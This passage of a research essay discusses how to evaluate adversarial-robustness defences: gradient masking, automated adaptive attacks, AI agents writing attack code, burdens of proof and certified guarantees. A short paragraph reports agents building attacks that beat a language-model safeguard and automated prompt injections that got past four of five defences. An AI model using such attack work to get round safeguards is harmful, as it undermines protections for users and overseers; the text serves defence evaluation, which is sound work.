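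A simple defence has fewer places for gradient masking to arise, but an attack can still overestimate its robustness. The network trained by adversarial interpolation runs as a single ordinary classifier, and its accuracy under PGD barely changed with 100 restarts, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only about half as high. A simple design and stable results were therefore not enough to make the PGD evaluation reliable. Tramèr and colleagues had made their search more varied than PGD on one loss by targeting each wrong class in turn, but every run still followed the same kind of gradient.

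Interpretable gradients are evidence that a network has some robustness, but they don't show how much. Tramèr and colleagues also found highly interpretable gradients in the network inside ME-Net, the defence that deletes pixels, yet that network kept only about 10% accuracy. A simple attack is less likely to contain mistakes and is easier to debug, but this makes the result more credible only if the attack also suits the defence.

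Together, the four reasons make a reasonable case, but they don't justify a precise figure. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether someone could push the accuracy lower, especially the 37%. The case would have been stronger if the attack had succeeded on planted examples and a different kind of attack, such as Square Attack, had failed to lower the accuracy further.

Comparing the defence with the network inside it can give evaluators a firmer reason to stop attacking. With Mixup Inference, for example, the adversarially trained network accounted for nearly all the accuracy that remained under attack, and researchers have attacked such networks for years.

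### Whether software can find the attack

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues claimed that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, and they cited AutoAttack's results as evidence. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand. On two of those four, it only partly succeeded, while the handmade attacks broke the defence completely. Detectors also made automated evaluation harder. More generally, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

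That last argument applies to a fixed attack, but software can also adapt an attack to the defence. Yao and colleagues noticed that most adaptive attacks reuse the same parts, and wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, to search through combinations of them. It first tries removing layers of the defence or approximating their gradients. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats the comparison on more images until one combination is left. Finally, it searches for another attack to use on the images where the first one failed.

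On 10 of 24 defences, this search broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test images than AutoAttack did. Three of the defences had handmade attacks for comparison:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Handmade attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of low-confidence images | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| Noise check and step counts | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |

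The search beat the handmade attack on the first defence and came close on the others. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues had deliberately kept the search from using the gradient-free method that worked best by hand. The handmade attack on the noise and step-count detector reached 0% with a larger budget, so that comparison is slightly unfair to the search. But the search's designers had learned from the 2020 attacks, so its success on these defences doesn't show how well it would do against a defence based on a new idea.

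The results also depended heavily on computing time. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network kept 64.91% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the normal search. When Yao and colleagues allowed up to 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The resulting attack took 38 hours to run, compared with less than three for AutoAttack. Without the 17.70% result, a reviewer might have thought the two automated tools agreed.

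AI agents can go further because they can read a defence's code and write new attack code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives the code for one of 51 real defence implementations and must produce 1,000 attacked images. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. Some defences may be robust enough to make this impossible, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%.

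The first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, shows where agents got stuck. Of the 51 implementations, the best agent got 31 running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full PGD attack work on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow. When gradients were misleading, the agents never found the right fix. In the conference version later that year, the best single agent broke 30% of real defences and the strongest ensemble 37%. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

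The 2026 results concern language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms that reached 80% success against a safeguard model, while the best of 33 existing methods reached 48%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, much as in the 2020 attacks on image defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed prompt injections, and its automated adaptive attacks got past four of them.

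Screening tools can also help a reviewer decide where to look. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that its program for detecting gradient masking was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many cases the program missed, and it comes from one researcher's test of their own tool.

Software has now built many adaptive attacks, so the 2020 claim is wrong about who can build one. No tool can yet guarantee a comprehensive evaluation, but neither can a human expert. An automated attack that succeeds is as good as a handmade one, because a short program can check that the image is within the budget, gets the wrong label and passes the detector. If the attack fails, it needs the same checks as any other failed attack. *Claudini* proposes automated research of this kind as the minimum standard for new defences, which seems reasonable now that it takes so little human effort.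 People still have to check that the threat model makes sense and that the tested code matches the defence in the paper.

### Whether complexity should raise the burden of proof

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer should be able to reject a robustness claim because the attack fails a basic check, without having to break the defence. A complex defence has more places where an attack can go wrong, so its evaluation needs more checking. Tramèr and colleagues also consider simplicity an advantage in a defence.

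Yao and colleagues' results seem to support this. Their automated search changed AutoAttack's figures by less than 0.1 points on six models based on adversarial training, while it lowered the figures for some defences with new mechanisms by tens of points. However, five of the six were top models on a leaderboard that already used AutoAttack, so they were unlikely to include models that AutoAttack could easily break. The comparison shows that standard tests are more reliable for ordinary networks, but not that complex defences are less robust.

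There is also a case for complex defences. After years of work on single networks, the best adversarially trained network in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests still failed on about 29% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Further progress may need parts that do something different. Extra parts sometimes help even against attackers who know about them. Tailored attacks on stacks of agent safeguards succeeded less often than the same attacks on an undefended agent, and *AutoDojo* found that some defences built into the system around the model still gave protection. A defence that is hard to evaluate may also still be strong, so a rule that favoured simple defences would reject some good ones.

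A higher burden of proof still seems right, because a reader can't distinguish a robust complex defence from one that merely defeats the tests. Designers can make that burden easier to meet by releasing a version with fixed random numbers, providing working gradients for every step, and publishing results with each part removed in turn. Carlini and colleagues also ask anyone who combines several techniques to explain why the combination should be useful. If removing a part makes no measurable difference under a strong attack, the designers should leave it out, since it only makes the next evaluation harder.

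### What certified guarantees offer

A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was good enough. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. If a label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ on the noisy copies, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58.

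The proof uses only the votes, so it holds however many networks, loss terms or random draws the defence uses to produce each one. A complex defence can therefore be certified, with rejection treated as one more label. The main obstacle is computation. The deep Bayes classifier needs 100 latent vectors to classify one CIFAR-10 image, so 100,000 votes would need 10 million latent vectors.

The number of votes also limits the guarantee. Even if all 100,000 agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at this noise level. That is well short of the 1.74 needed to cover every change of 8/255. More noise would allow a larger radius but would also make the images harder to classify.

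Carlini and colleagues add that proofs of robustness usually cover only a specific set of test images. With smoothing, the defender can compute a radius for each new image within which the label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. A certificate for one norm may also give little protection under another. For methods that analyse the network directly, the verification software can itself be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

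Certificates and attacks are most useful together. If, at a given radius, a defence has a certified accuracy of 40% and the strongest attack leaves 55% accuracy, its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Better proofs can narrow this range from below and better attacks from above. Most complex defences have no certificate, so their only proven lower limit is zero.
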